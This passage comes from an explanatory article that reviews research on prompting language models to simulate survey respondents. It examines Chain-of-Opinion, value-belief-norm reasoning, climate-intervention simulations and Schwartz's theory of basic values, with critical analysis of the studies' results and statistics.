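Personas did better when they came from the target survey. The researchers built them from a share of each GSS respondent's answers, added recorded demographics, and predicted the answers to the remaining questions. These personas beat the single-attribute prompt when they drew on at least 40% of the questions. With 80%, they did better on all three random splits, scoring 0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169. The method resembles how Hwang's team used past opinions, except that a model first turned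 the answers into a description. The study didn't test whether the description works better than the answers themselves.

### A rule for choosing

The right facts to include depend mainly on what data the pollster has.

| Available data | What to put in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Several hundred people's answers to the target question, and other facts about them | The five or so facts most strongly correlated with the answers. Fit a regression as well, since it may do the job alone. |
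| Carol's past opinions on the topic, but nobody's answers to the new question | The three to eight opinions closest to the question by embedding, plus her party, ideology and main demographics. Use a model's ranking instead if it does better on questions she has already answered. |
| Only Carol's demographics | Attributes that have divided people on similar questions. If earlier surveys show near agreement, leave the persona out. |
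| No individual records, only a population to simulate | One group attribute per prompt, or backstories matched to the population. Avoid personas based on shopping or reviews. |

Before relying on the chosen facts, the pollster should test them on questions that people have already answered. The test should compare prompts containing the chosen facts with prompts containing no facts, all the facts, and the same number of facts picked at random. If the chosen facts don't predict answers better than the random ones, the selection method isn't worth using. If they also don't predict better than the full list, it is simplest to give the model every fact.

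## Reasoning from values to beliefs and norms

After a pollster has chosen which facts about Carol to include, the model uses them to answer as she would. In the third step of Chain-of-Opinion (COO), it infers Carol's values, then her beliefs and norms, and then picks an option. Do and colleagues took this order from value-belief-norm (VBN) theory, which social scientists developed in the 1990s to explain why people support the environmental movement.

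### The chain from values to action

In *A Value-Belief-Norm Theory of Support for Social Movements*, Stern, Dietz and colleagues (1999) ask why people who aren't activists still sign petitions, accept higher taxes or change what they buy to support a cause. They answer that supporters feel an obligation to act. Self-interest doesn't explain this support well, since everyone benefits from cleaner air whether or not they helped pay for it. The theory traces the obligation back through a chain of beliefs and values, which the right-hand column applies to an imaginary woman whose city wants to raise water bills to clean up a river.

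| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | General priorities | She cares about other people's welfare |
| Ecological worldview | A broad belief that human activity seriously harms a fragile natural world | She thinks people are upsetting the balance of nature |
| Awareness of consequences | A belief that a problem threatens something she values | She thinks the dirty river makes children ill |
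| Ascribed responsibility | A belief that her own actions add to the threat or could reduce it | She thinks her payment would help |
| Personal norm | A felt obligation to act | She would feel guilty if she opposed the higher bill |
| Support | What she does | She accepts the higher bill |

Each link directly affects the next and may also affect later ones. The middle of the chain comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who argued in the 1970s that people help others when they see that someone will suffer and believe they can prevent it. Stern and colleagues extended this from concern for others to any value. They also used Schwartz's later classification of human values into four broad groups: altruism, self-interest, tradition and openness to change. In the environmental case, altruism should strengthen the beliefs later in the chain, while self-interest and tradition should weaken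 them.

People think less of themselves when they break a personal norm, whereas breaking a social norm risks other people's disapproval. Stern and colleagues chose personal norms because a movement that wants to change society can't rely on existing social norms.

The last link covers three kinds of support: private behaviour such as shopping, acceptance of costly policies, and low-risk political acts such as writing to an official. A person's means and circumstances affect which kind they give. Someone who can't afford an electric car may write a letter instead. The theory isn't meant to explain committed activism, which may depend more on whether people come to see themselves as activists.

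The theory also accounts well for Carol and Ruth's disagreement over armed teachers. Both value children's safety, but they differ at the stage the theory calls awareness of consequences.

### How well the theory predicted

In June 1994, Stern and colleagues surveyed 420 US adults by telephone. They asked 26 questions about values, five about ecological worldview, nine about consequences and nine about obligations. They didn't measure ascribed responsibility, so the survey tested the chain without that link. The obligation questions were meant to measure personal norms, but only three concerned the respondent's own obligations. The other six concerned those of government and business. A scale using only the three personal questions gave much the same results, except that it predicted political acts less well.

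The researchers used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's reported behaviour these answers explained. They compared VBN theory with three rival theories, which trace environmentalism to cultural outlook, the priorities people adopt once they are well off, and a belief that nature is sacred, respectively.

| Behaviour | VBN theory | Three rivals together | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
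| Green shopping | 19% | 9% | 23% |
| Willingness to make sacrifices | 35% | 20% | 38% |
| Low-risk political acts | 30% | 19% | 39% |
| Joining a demonstration | 4% | 5% | 7% |

The personal norm was the only psychological variable that predicted all three kinds of ordinary support. As the theory predicts, it had no clear effect on demonstrating.

These are respectable results for a survey, but the prediction errors are still large. Explaining 35% of the variance makes the typical error in predicting someone's score about 19% smaller than guessing the average for everyone, and explaining 19% makes it about 10% smaller. Even these reductions are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers fitted the regression to the same people whose behaviour it explained. The comparison with rival theories is also somewhat unfair, because the survey measured each of four cultural outlooks with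 only two questions, and the answers to some of the pairs were poorly correlated.

In the survey, norms and awareness of consequences alone explained 18% of the variation in shopping, 32% in willingness to sacrifice and 22% in political acts. Adding values and worldview raised these figures by only two, three and eight percentage points. This fits a theory in which values work mainly through norms, but it also means that knowing someone's values does little to improve a prediction already based on their norms.

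A survey taken at one moment can't show what causes what. People may recycle more because they feel obliged to, or they may come to feel that everyone should recycle because they already do. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the causal order and found the data consistent with it.

Later European studies filled some of the gaps. *Factors Influencing the Acceptability of Energy Policies* (Steg, Dreijerink and Abrahamse, 2005) also measured ascribed responsibility and found that each variable in the chain was related to the next among Dutch respondents. *Value Orientations and Environmental Beliefs in Five Countries* (De Groot and Steg, 2007) separated concern for people from concern for nature, which the American survey had failed to do, using samples from Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Both studies strengthen the case for the theory as an account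 of environmentalism, but neither tested whether it applies to opinions about guns.

### The third step of COO

COO compresses the chain into one prompt. In the notation used earlier, E_rel is the set of attributes that survived the filter, I_rel is the set of top-ranked past opinions, Q is the question with its options and G is the model's output:

environmental values → personal beliefs and norms → â = G([E_rel, I_rel, Q])

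Here â is the predicted answer. The model receives three instructions and carries them out in a single reply:

1. Go through the person's demographics and ideology one by one and infer their "social and environmental values".
2. Go through their past opinions and, with those values in mind, infer their beliefs and norms.
3. Say which option they are likely to choose.

The prompt uses the same wording for all 15 OpinionQA topics, so the model looks for environmental values even when the question is about guns or gender. If the pollster has no attributes or no past opinions, the prompt leaves out the corresponding instruction.

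Suppose the filter has kept Carol's party, ideology, region and religion. The model might write that a conservative Republican probably values independence and distrusts regulation, that a Southerner probably sees guns as ordinary household items, and that a weekly churchgoer probably values family and duty. It then reasons from her past opinions. Some of the guns in her home are loaded, so she presumably believes they protect her. She worries a little about mass shootings, so she must think guns can end up in the wrong hands. She says it is essential for gun owners to warn visitors who have children, which suggests she thinks owners have a duty to prevent accidents.

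Carol's supposed values suggest the answer "not too much", while her beliefs and sense of duty suggest "a fair amount", which is the answer she gave. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh her values against her beliefs and sense of duty, so the model could choose either answer and give a plausible reason for it.

The inferred values can also merely restate the respondent's listed attributes. In Do and colleagues' illustration, the model infers that a liberal Democrat with a postgraduate degree is likely to hold "liberal values", although her ideology is already on the list.

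### Three predictions and a vote

The fourth step repeats the third with the top 8, 10 and 12 past opinions and keeps the most common answer. If the model predicts "not too much" for Carol with eight opinions and "a fair amount" with 10 and with 12, COO answers "a fair amount". The published method has no rule for a three-way tie. COO needs five model calls for each question: one to filter the attributes, one to rank the opinions and three to predict the answer.

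The step is a variant of self-consistency, an existing technique in which a model answers the same prompt several times and the majority answer is used. Do and colleagues vary the number of opinions because GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer when it had only eight. *ChOiRe* (Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, includes an example in which GPT-4 had eight opinions and said it couldn't determine whether a respondent worried about paying bills. It answered "worry a little" with 10 opinions and with 12.

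The table shows the accuracy of each separate run and of the vote.

| Past opinions in the prompt | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.16% | 53.08% | 59.11% | 54.56% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 52.90% | 58.88% | 53.62% |
| 12 | 51.60% | 52.03% | 59.18% | 54.21% |
| Vote over all three | 52.66% | 53.58% | 59.42% | 54.40% |

Voting raised the two ChatGPT models' scores by half a point compared with using eight opinions alone, but Mistral did slightly better without it. GPT-4 left 3.4% of questions unanswered with eight opinions, 1.4% with 10 and none with 12. A single prompt with 12 opinions would therefore have eliminated the unanswered questions while scoring only 0.24 points lower than the vote.

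### What COO achieved

Do and colleagues tested COO on 375 people from OpinionQA. They treated a fifth of each person's answers as known and predicted up to 15 of the others, for a total of 5,603 predictions. The models date from 2023 and have long been superseded. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ChatGPT-Instruct is a related model that completes text instead of chatting.

| Prompt | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-Instruct | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
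|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts about the person | 46.60% | 44.91% | 41.24% | not tested |
| All attributes, eight closest opinions (the basic prompt) | 50.22% | 51.95% | 44.16% | 57.98% |
| Basic prompt, step-by-step reasoning | 49.96% | 51.90% | 52.25% | not tested |
| Basic prompt, step-by-step reasoning, vote over five answers | 50.58% | 52.06% | 53.14% | not tested |
| Basic prompt, VBN reasoning | 51.38% | 52.61% | 53.59% | not tested |
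| Selected facts, no reasoning | 51.19% | 52.97% | 45.23% | not tested |
| Selected facts, VBN reasoning | 52.16% | 53.08% | 54.56% | 59.11% |
| Full COO | 52.66% | 53.58% | 54.40% | 59.42% |

The reported improvement of up to 4% is relative. In percentage points, COO beat the best rival prompt by 2.1 on ChatGPT, 1.5 on ChatGPT-Instruct and 1.3 on Mistral. On GPT-4, it beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points, but the researchers couldn't afford to run the step-by-step prompts on that model, so we don't know whether ordinary reasoning and a vote would have done as well.

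COO's gain over the basic prompt came from different steps in different models. ChatGPT gained 2.44 points, of which selecting the facts contributed 0.97, VBN reasoning 0.97 and the vote 0.50. For ChatGPT-Instruct, VBN reasoning added only 0.11 points once the model had the selected facts. Mistral gained more than nine points from VBN reasoning, but the plain instruction to work step by step had already raised its accuracy by eight. Do and colleagues call that eight-point rise slight, which it isn't. The rise suggests that Mistral needed to write something before answering, whether or not it followed VBN theory.

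A fourth kind of prompt, which told the model to criticise and revise its own answer, lowered the accuracy of all three models tested. ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 43.14%, below its score when given no facts about the person.

The results also varied widely by topic. Compared with the basic prompt, ChatGPT gained 11.6 points on misinformation and 3.2 on guns but lost 5.8 on political views, where one might expect reasoning about values to help most. GPT-4 lost accuracy on five of the 15 topics, including race and global attitudes. Some of this variation is probably noise. GPT-4's score on race fell from 55.17% to 50.57%, which matches a drop from 48 to 44 correct answers out of 87, and most of its other topic scores also fit samples of around 100 questions. If its samples were that small, a change of four or five points on one topic could easily be chance.

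COO also costs more to run. With ChatGPT, it used an average of 3,227 tokens per question, compared with 563 for the basic prompt and 996 for step-by-step reasoning with a vote. At September 2024 prices, the whole test cost $14.05 with COO and $3.01 with the basic prompt. The difference is trivial for a survey of this size but would matter for an assistant with millions of users.

### When facts are missing

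Do and colleagues also ran ChatGPT without some or all of the facts.

| Facts available | Basic prompt | COO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.60% | 47.79% |
| Attributes only | 47.16% | 50.13% |
| Past opinions only | 49.22% | 51.66% |
| Both | 50.22% | 52.66% |

Removing past opinions lowered COO's score by 2.5 points, while removing the attributes lowered it by one point, so past opinions were again more useful.

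The second row is the paper's best evidence for reasoning about values. Given only Carol's attributes, COO would filter them, infer her values and take a vote among the model's answers. ChatGPT was nearly as accurate this way as with the basic prompt and every fact. But the test didn't include ordinary step-by-step reasoning with the same attributes and vote, so we can't tell whether the inferred values were responsible. In the first row, where there is nothing to reason about, the vote alone raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

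### Consistency and human ratings

Do and colleagues say that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is unreliable because the model uses different facts each time it runs. They gave ChatGPT 100 questions and sampled five answers to each question at each of three temperatures. With step-by-step prompting, all five answers agreed on 58% to 82% of the questions, depending on the temperature, compared with 62% to 88% with VBN reasoning. The figures in the paper's earlier version show agreement falling as the temperature rises, as we would expect. The final paper's appendix describes the opposite, which looks like a mistake.

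The difference of a few questions in a hundred is small, and a model can be consistent without being accurate. If it answered "not too much" to every question about Carol, it would be perfectly consistent even if its answers were wrong.

The paper's example of an inconsistent answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT had to predict how much an older, widowed man of moderate views blamed violence in video games for gun violence. In one run it answered "not at all" and explained that his opinions gave no indication either way. In another it answered "not too much" and cited several of those opinions, including that he never watched programmes about guns. Do and colleagues attribute the different answers to the different explanations, but in both replies the answer comes first. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have produced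 it.

Three undergraduates then rated samples of 100 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Rating of the VBN reasoning | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonable it was | 2.85 | 2.87 | 2.90 | 2.58 |
| How well it followed the instructions | 2.91 | 2.95 | 2.21 | 2.16 |

The raters agreed with each other fairly well and found the reasoning plausible, but they couldn't check whether it was true because OpinionQA doesn't include a values questionnaire for its respondents. They would rate a model highly for inferring that Carol values independence if that sounded right for a conservative, even if she cared far more about order.

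GPT-4 often skipped the item-by-item analysis. When asked how often a very conservative Southern man listened to podcasts about guns, it discussed a few of his attributes and answered "hardly ever". The raters gave this response full marks for reasonableness but the lowest mark for following instructions. GPT-4 was still the most accurate of the four models, so a model can predict well without thoroughly analyzing every fact.

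### Is the theory doing the work?

COO uses the names of the theory's variables but doesn't measure any of them. Stern and colleagues asked people 26 questions to find out their values, while COO has a model guess them from demographics and ideology. COO's prompt leaves out ecological worldview, awareness of consequences and ascribed responsibility, and it combines beliefs and norms into a single item. Stern and colleagues' survey of the American public therefore doesn't support COO's procedure.

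The outcome also differs, because VBN theory explains what people do for a cause, whereas most survey questions are about what they think. Carol's question is about how much easy access to guns contributes to violence. In the theory's terms, her answer is an awareness of consequences, which falls in the middle of the chain, before any norm. Asking the model for her norms before her view of the consequences reverses this order.

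Moving the theory from the environment to guns is easier to defend. Stern and colleagues meant it to cover social movements generally, and mention civil rights, labour and religious fundamentalism. But they expected each movement to have its own values and its own beliefs about what threatens them. The threatened value might be independence for gun owners who fear regulation, or their children's safety for parents who want stricter laws. To apply the theory faithfully, one would ask the model what Carol values, what she thinks threatens it, whether she thinks she can do anything about it, and what she therefore feels obliged to do. The answers might help predict whether she would sign a petition, but they would be much less useful for predicting whether she ever goes to a shooting range.

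VBN reasoning makes the model go through the facts about a person one at a time, and that alone might improve its predictions. The final paper doesn't include a control prompt that asks for the same item-by-item analysis without mentioning values, beliefs or norms. The 2023 version has a close substitute, because its third step told the model to answer by "explaining and analyzing each of the Opinions and Demographic Information". Both versions use the same number of people and questions, and their baseline scores match to the second decimal place.

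| Prompt | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-Instruct | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected facts, item-by-item analysis | 51.90% | 53.01% | 54.21% | 59.02% |
| Selected facts, VBN reasoning | 52.16% | 53.08% | 54.56% | 59.11% |
| Full method, item-by-item analysis | 52.21% | 53.26% | 54.43% | 59.30% |
| Full method, VBN reasoning | 52.66% | 53.58% | 54.40% | 59.42% |

In the full method, switching to VBN reasoning raised scores by 0.45 percentage points for ChatGPT, 0.32 for ChatGPT-Instruct and 0.12 for GPT-4, and lowered Mistral's by 0.03. ChatGPT's gain is about 25 answers out of 5,603. With ChatGPT, COO beat the best rival prompt by 2.08 points, and it led by 1.63 without VBN reasoning.

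Chance could account for the rest. If one version was right and the other wrong on a tenth of the 5,603 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.1/5603), or 0.42 percentage points, about the same as ChatGPT's gain from the VBN terms. By the same estimate, COO's two-point lead over the best competing method is probably not due to chance.

Even the small gain that remains may come from the order of the response rather than from the theory. The item-by-item and step-by-step prompts both asked for the answer first and the explanation second, while the VBN prompt asks for the analysis first. A model that followed the format could therefore reason before answering only under the VBN prompt. Some replies printed in the 2023 version give the reasoning first despite the instruction, so the effect may have been partial, but it favours VBN reasoning in every comparison.

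A pollster could test whether the VBN terms themselves improve the scores by giving a current model three prompts with the same facts and questions. Each prompt would ask for two blocks of analysis and then an answer. The first would use the VBN terms, the second would use neutral headings such as "what these attributes suggest" and "what these opinions suggest", and the third would use terms from an unrelated theory. Running each prompt several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. If the neutral prompt did as well as the VBN one, as the evidence so far suggests it would, the pollster could drop the theory and still have the model go through all the facts before answering.

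### Other psychological scaffolds

Researchers have tried other theories in the same role. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) call their method PB&J, for the psychology of behaviour and judgments. PB&J starts from an answer Carol has already given, whereas COO reasons from facts about her to her next answer. A model writes a possible rationale for the answer, and both go into her persona. The researchers guide the rationales with what they call psychological scaffolds. One is the Big Five, a standard description of personality by five traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Another is primal world beliefs, which are very general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous.

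A rationale based on world beliefs might be that Carol keeps a gun loaded because she sees the world as dangerous. That could help with a question about crime or policing, but it could also be wrong, since she may simply have grown up in a house where people kept their guns loaded.

PB&J's tests come closer to providing the missing control, because they compare scaffolded rationales with a model's ordinary reasoning. The scaffolded rationales predicted both survey opinions and film preferences better. This is some evidence that a psychological theory can help more than an instruction to think, but it doesn't support VBN reasoning in particular, because PB&J uses different theories and a different procedure.

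A model's rationale is still a guess about a person's reasons. Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) built the dataset *PrimeX* by asking people directly. It contains the survey opinions of 858 US residents, their written explanations for some of those opinions, and their answers to a questionnaire on primal world beliefs. Both the explanations and the measured beliefs helped predict people's other opinions.

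PB&J's synthetic rationales performed about as well as ones that people had written, so a pollster can still use rationales when the respondents can't be reached again. If they can be reached, the pollster should probably ask them for their reasons. Carol, for example, might say she wants gun owners to warn visitors with children because a neighbour's grandson was once hurt, or because she thinks most accidents come from carelessness. Neither reason follows from her party, her region or any value that a model might infer from them.

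## Testing value-belief-norm prompts against real experiments

The tests of Chain-of-Opinion (COO) measured how well a model predicts an answer that someone has already given. A campaign choosing between two messages for people like Carol instead needs to know how much each message would change their answers. Li and Ji (2026) used a large experiment on climate change to test whether VBN reasoning helps predict these changes. Climate is a fairer test of the theory than guns, since Stern and colleagues devised it to explain support for environmentalism.

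### Treatment effects

To find out what a message does, researchers show it to a randomly chosen group of people and compare them with a control group who haven't seen it. The average treatment effect is

ATE = (average answer of the treated group) − (average answer of the control group)

Suppose six people rate their belief in climate change from 0 to 100, three of them after reading a message. Two simulations are meant to reproduce their answers.

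| | Control group | Group that read the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 60, 70, 80 | 62, 72, 82 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 57, 67, 77 | 66, 76, 86 | 9 |
| Simulation B | 45, 55, 65 | 47, 57, 67 | 2 |

Simulation A misses each answer by only three or four points, but it is too low for the control group and too high for the group that saw the message, so it makes the message's effect look more than four times as large as it is. Simulation B misses every answer by 15 points but gets the effect exactly right, because the error is the same in both groups and cancels out.

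### The experiment and its simulation

The human data come from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention group was told that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of climate change, and another wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies. They could also do the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers had a real tree planted for each page completed, up to eight.

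The effects were small. The largest increases were 2.3 points out of 100 for belief and 2.6 for policy support. No intervention increased tree planting. Several reduced it, and these took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. Academics and members of the public forecast the tree-planting results no better than simple rules such as predicting "no effect".

Li and Ji simulated 59,508 of the participants with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small models that are now well behind the best. They counted 62 countries because they merged Taiwan with China. Each profile gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, self-rated social status and politics, and the person's estimate of the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused climate change. For treated participants, the prompt also included the text of the intervention.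 They put all three outcomes, including tree planting, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The study compared a plain prompt with an example-based prompt and a value-belief-norm (VBN) prompt. The example-based prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. The VBN prompt worked in two steps. In the first step, the model picked out two to four relevant facts from the profile and decided whether the person put their own status and wealth first, put other people and nature first, or did neither clearly. It then rated the person's awareness of consequences, ascribed responsibility and personal norm as low, medium or high, and wrote a short summary of how these would affect the answer. In the second, the model received this plan with the profile and answered the survey.

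This is closer to the theory than COO's prompt, which mentions neither awareness of consequences nor responsibility. But the plan still departs from the theory by omitting ecological worldview and, for the belief questions, redefining responsibility as attributing climate change to human activity. Someone can accept that humans cause climate change without thinking that her own actions matter.

### Individual answers and effects

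The table gives average errors in points for the plain prompt. Li and Ji calculated each intervention's effect separately in each country, then averaged the errors.

| | Regression | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Effects on belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effects on policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effects on tree planting | 7.0–7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |
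| All effects | 4.3–4.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

The models predicted individuals nearly as well as regression did, but their error on effects was about twice as large. A model that predicted individuals well in a given country did not reliably predict effects well there.

The example-based prompt improved individual fit but made the estimated treatment effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. This is odd because the examples for treated personas came from people who had received the treatment, so they carried some information about its effects. Most researchers would choose a prompt by its fit to individuals and would therefore have chosen this one.

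The VBN prompt made the models' effect estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations. It cut the average error substantially, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but the models were still less accurate than regression.

Li and Ji give two conflicting descriptions of their regressions, so it is unclear what the regression results show. According to their methods section, they fitted a separate regression for each experimental group, which would have used data from people who received the treatment. A note to their results instead describes regressions on demographics fitted to all the groups together. Those regressions couldn't have distinguished treated people from untreated ones, so they would have predicted almost no effect for any intervention. If the note is right, ignoring the interventions altogether would have produced better forecasts than all three language models, even with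 VBN prompts.

Nobody could have scored close to zero, because the measured effects are themselves noisy. An average country had about 960 participants, or 80 in each of the 12 groups. Todorova, Steyrl and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs*, report how widely the control group's answers varied: standard deviations of 24.7 points for belief, 19.8 for policy support and, on the same scale, about 43 for tree planting. With 80 people in each group, the expected gap between a measured effect and the true one is roughly

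0.8 × SD × √(2/80)

which comes to 3.1, 2.5 and 5.4 points, or 3.7 on average. Most of regression's error could therefore be noise in the human results.

When true effects are this small, a model can also improve its score just by changing its answers less in response to interventions. The VBN prompt may have caused this. Its first step, as Li and Ji print it, contains the profile and the question but no intervention. If they ran it that way, a persona would get much the same plan with or without an intervention, and the plan would keep its answers steady. That would reduce false reactions without improving the model's predictions of which interventions work.

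The study also can't show whether the improvement came from the theory or from reasoning in general. Li and Ji first tested five alternatives to the plain prompt, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning, on 5,093 people from the control group. Average individual error was 23.8 points with the plain prompt, 23.8 with VBN reasoning, 24.9 with ordinary reasoning and 22.9 with examples. Of these alternatives, they kept only the VBN and example-based prompts for the full test. Because a control group has no treatment effects, the first test couldn't show whether ordinary reasoning would have improved the predicted effects as much as VBN reasoning did.

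### The gap between values and action

The VBN prompt also changed how strongly simulated people's answers correlated with each other. The correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.75 in GPT's simulation with VBN prompts. Squaring these figures shows that belief accounts for about 1% of the variation in planting among the real participants and 56% in the simulation.

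People often don't act on their stated values, a pattern psychologists call the value-action gap. Todorova and colleagues measured it in the same experiment's control group, using 19 facts about each person and their country, such as political orientation, trust in climate science and whether they saw themselves as environmentalists. These facts explained 57% of the variation in belief in climate change and 46% in policy support, but only 10% in tree planting. Liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did, but politics made no clear difference to how many trees people planted. Older people planted more. About half the participants completed all eight pages, perhaps because they had been told the maximum and decided to reach it.

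A profile doesn't show whether someone has 15 minutes to spare or likes to finish what they start. Li and Ji simulated belief, policy support and action separately, so the models weren't copying their earlier answers to stay consistent. But each simulation started from the same few facts, and under the VBN prompt the model inferred values and a sense of obligation from them before every answer. A persona with a strong environmental norm therefore believed in climate change and planted trees, as the theory predicts.

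The evidence for the theory may overstate the link between people's attitudes and their behaviour. Stern and colleagues asked people what they did or would be willing to do, and these self-reports tend to match attitudes more closely than actual behaviour does. Todorova and colleagues cite a study of clothes shopping in which psychological and demographic factors explained 62% of the variation in how sustainably people said they shopped, but 12% of the variation in how many clothes they bought.

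Li and Ji tried to weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour by changing GPT's prompt. One version described people's views and everyday behaviour as "related but distinct" and instructed the model to infer them separately. Another stated that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than opinion because of habit, cost and social context. The instructions improved the estimated effects on attitudes but generally not the estimated effects on action. The tree-planting estimates improved for some interventions, but the model overcorrected for others.

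The problem seems to go beyond an exaggerated correlation. Li and Ji also rewrote three interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. In one reversed version, 99% of scientists attributed climate change to natural cycles. GPT's estimates for belief and policy support responded to the changes, but its estimates for tree planting, which required people to work through pages of numbers, followed no coherent pattern. The model captured some of what makes an argument persuasive but little of what motivates people to keep working on the task.

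Simulated people are too coherent on other subjects as well. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026), models exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. Regressions also explained far more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the human ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar work on simulated philosophers, whose views on different questions correlate too strongly. For Carol's campaign, a simulation could wrongly show that every message that changes minds also brings out volunteers.

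### Two more climate experiments

Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other experiments, with 20,785 participants in total. One tested six ways to protect people against climate disinformation in 12 countries, and the other tested two messages about scientific consensus in 27 countries. Lower figures are better.

| Prompt | Disinformation: individuals | Disinformation: effects | Consensus: individuals | Consensus: effects |
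|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.1 | 26.5 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| With examples | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| VBN | 29.7 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the VBN prompt was the worst at predicting individuals and the best at predicting effects. It predicted effects much better than the plain prompt in the disinformation experiment, mainly because the plain prompt was so inaccurate. The plain prompt's average error was 26.5 points, which means the model predicted changes in belief or behaviour of a size that short interventions almost never produce. On the consensus messages, the VBN prompt improved on the plain prompt by only 0.3 of a point. The example-based prompt had made predictions of effects worse in the main experiment, but it improved them on disinformation and made no real difference on consensus, so it may not make them worse in general.

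### Newer models and other subjects

Models can estimate current climate opinion well. People usually underestimate how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict these guesses in 125 countries. The best model was off by about 5 percentage points, which is about as accurate as regression. Such predictions could help a government find the countries where people most underestimate each other, but they don't show whether correcting the mistake would change anything.

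Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, tested that with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They simulated two experiments that corrected people's guesses. One told Americans that 79% of their fellow Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Among real participants, the correction raised intentions to speak up about climate change by 0.007 standard deviations, practically nothing, and Sonnet's estimate was 0.028. In the second experiment, the real effect was 0.031 and Sonnet's estimate was 0.040. Both estimates fell within the margin of 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance.

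A forecast of no effect would have passed too. It passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin

where b is the human effect and SE its standard error. For the American experiment the left side is 0.053, so the researchers could have known before running the model that a pass would prove little. The correction did change what Americans believed about each other, by 0.351 standard deviations, and there Sonnet's estimate was only 0.065. Here the model reacted too little, whereas the disinformation results suggest that small models can react far too much.

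Shao and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's forecasts for 70 survey experiments. The forecasts were close enough to the human result in 58 of 156 comparisons, but in 42 of those, a forecast of zero effect was also close enough. The other 16 are better evidence, because a model that ignored the treatments would have produced fewer than two such matches.

Real behaviour is hard to predict outside climate research too. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two trials that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Official records showed who did. Models fine-tuned on a fifth of each trial's data came close to the vaccination rate in each group, but even they couldn't be shown to predict the effects of the encouragement better than a forecast of no effect.

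The most encouraging results come from asking models to forecast treatment effects directly, without simulating people. Vivalt did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), giving models the registered plans of economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. The older GPT-5.1 scored 0.030 on the same papers. Current models can therefore predict the effects of interventions to some extent, at least in economics. Vivalt didn't test whether they would lose this ability when simulating one participant at a time, or whether a VBN prompt would help them keep it. A campaign that needs only the average effect of a message could ask a model to forecast it directly, without using personas.

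## Using measured values in place of demographics

In the value-belief-norm prompts, a model inferred people's values from facts such as their party, age or country. A questionnaire can measure values directly in a few minutes. Most research that measures them this way uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Stern and colleagues had borrowed the theory's four groups of values for their account of environmentalism.

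### Ten values in a circle

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) defines ten basic values by the goal each one expresses. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the last value, stimulation, is next to the first, self-direction, on the circle.

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
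| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
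| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |

Neighbouring values have compatible goals, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Someone can usually pursue both power and achievement, but chasing personal success leaves less time for helping people in need. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, for example, has its strongest positive correlation with tradition and its weakest or most negative one with hedonism.

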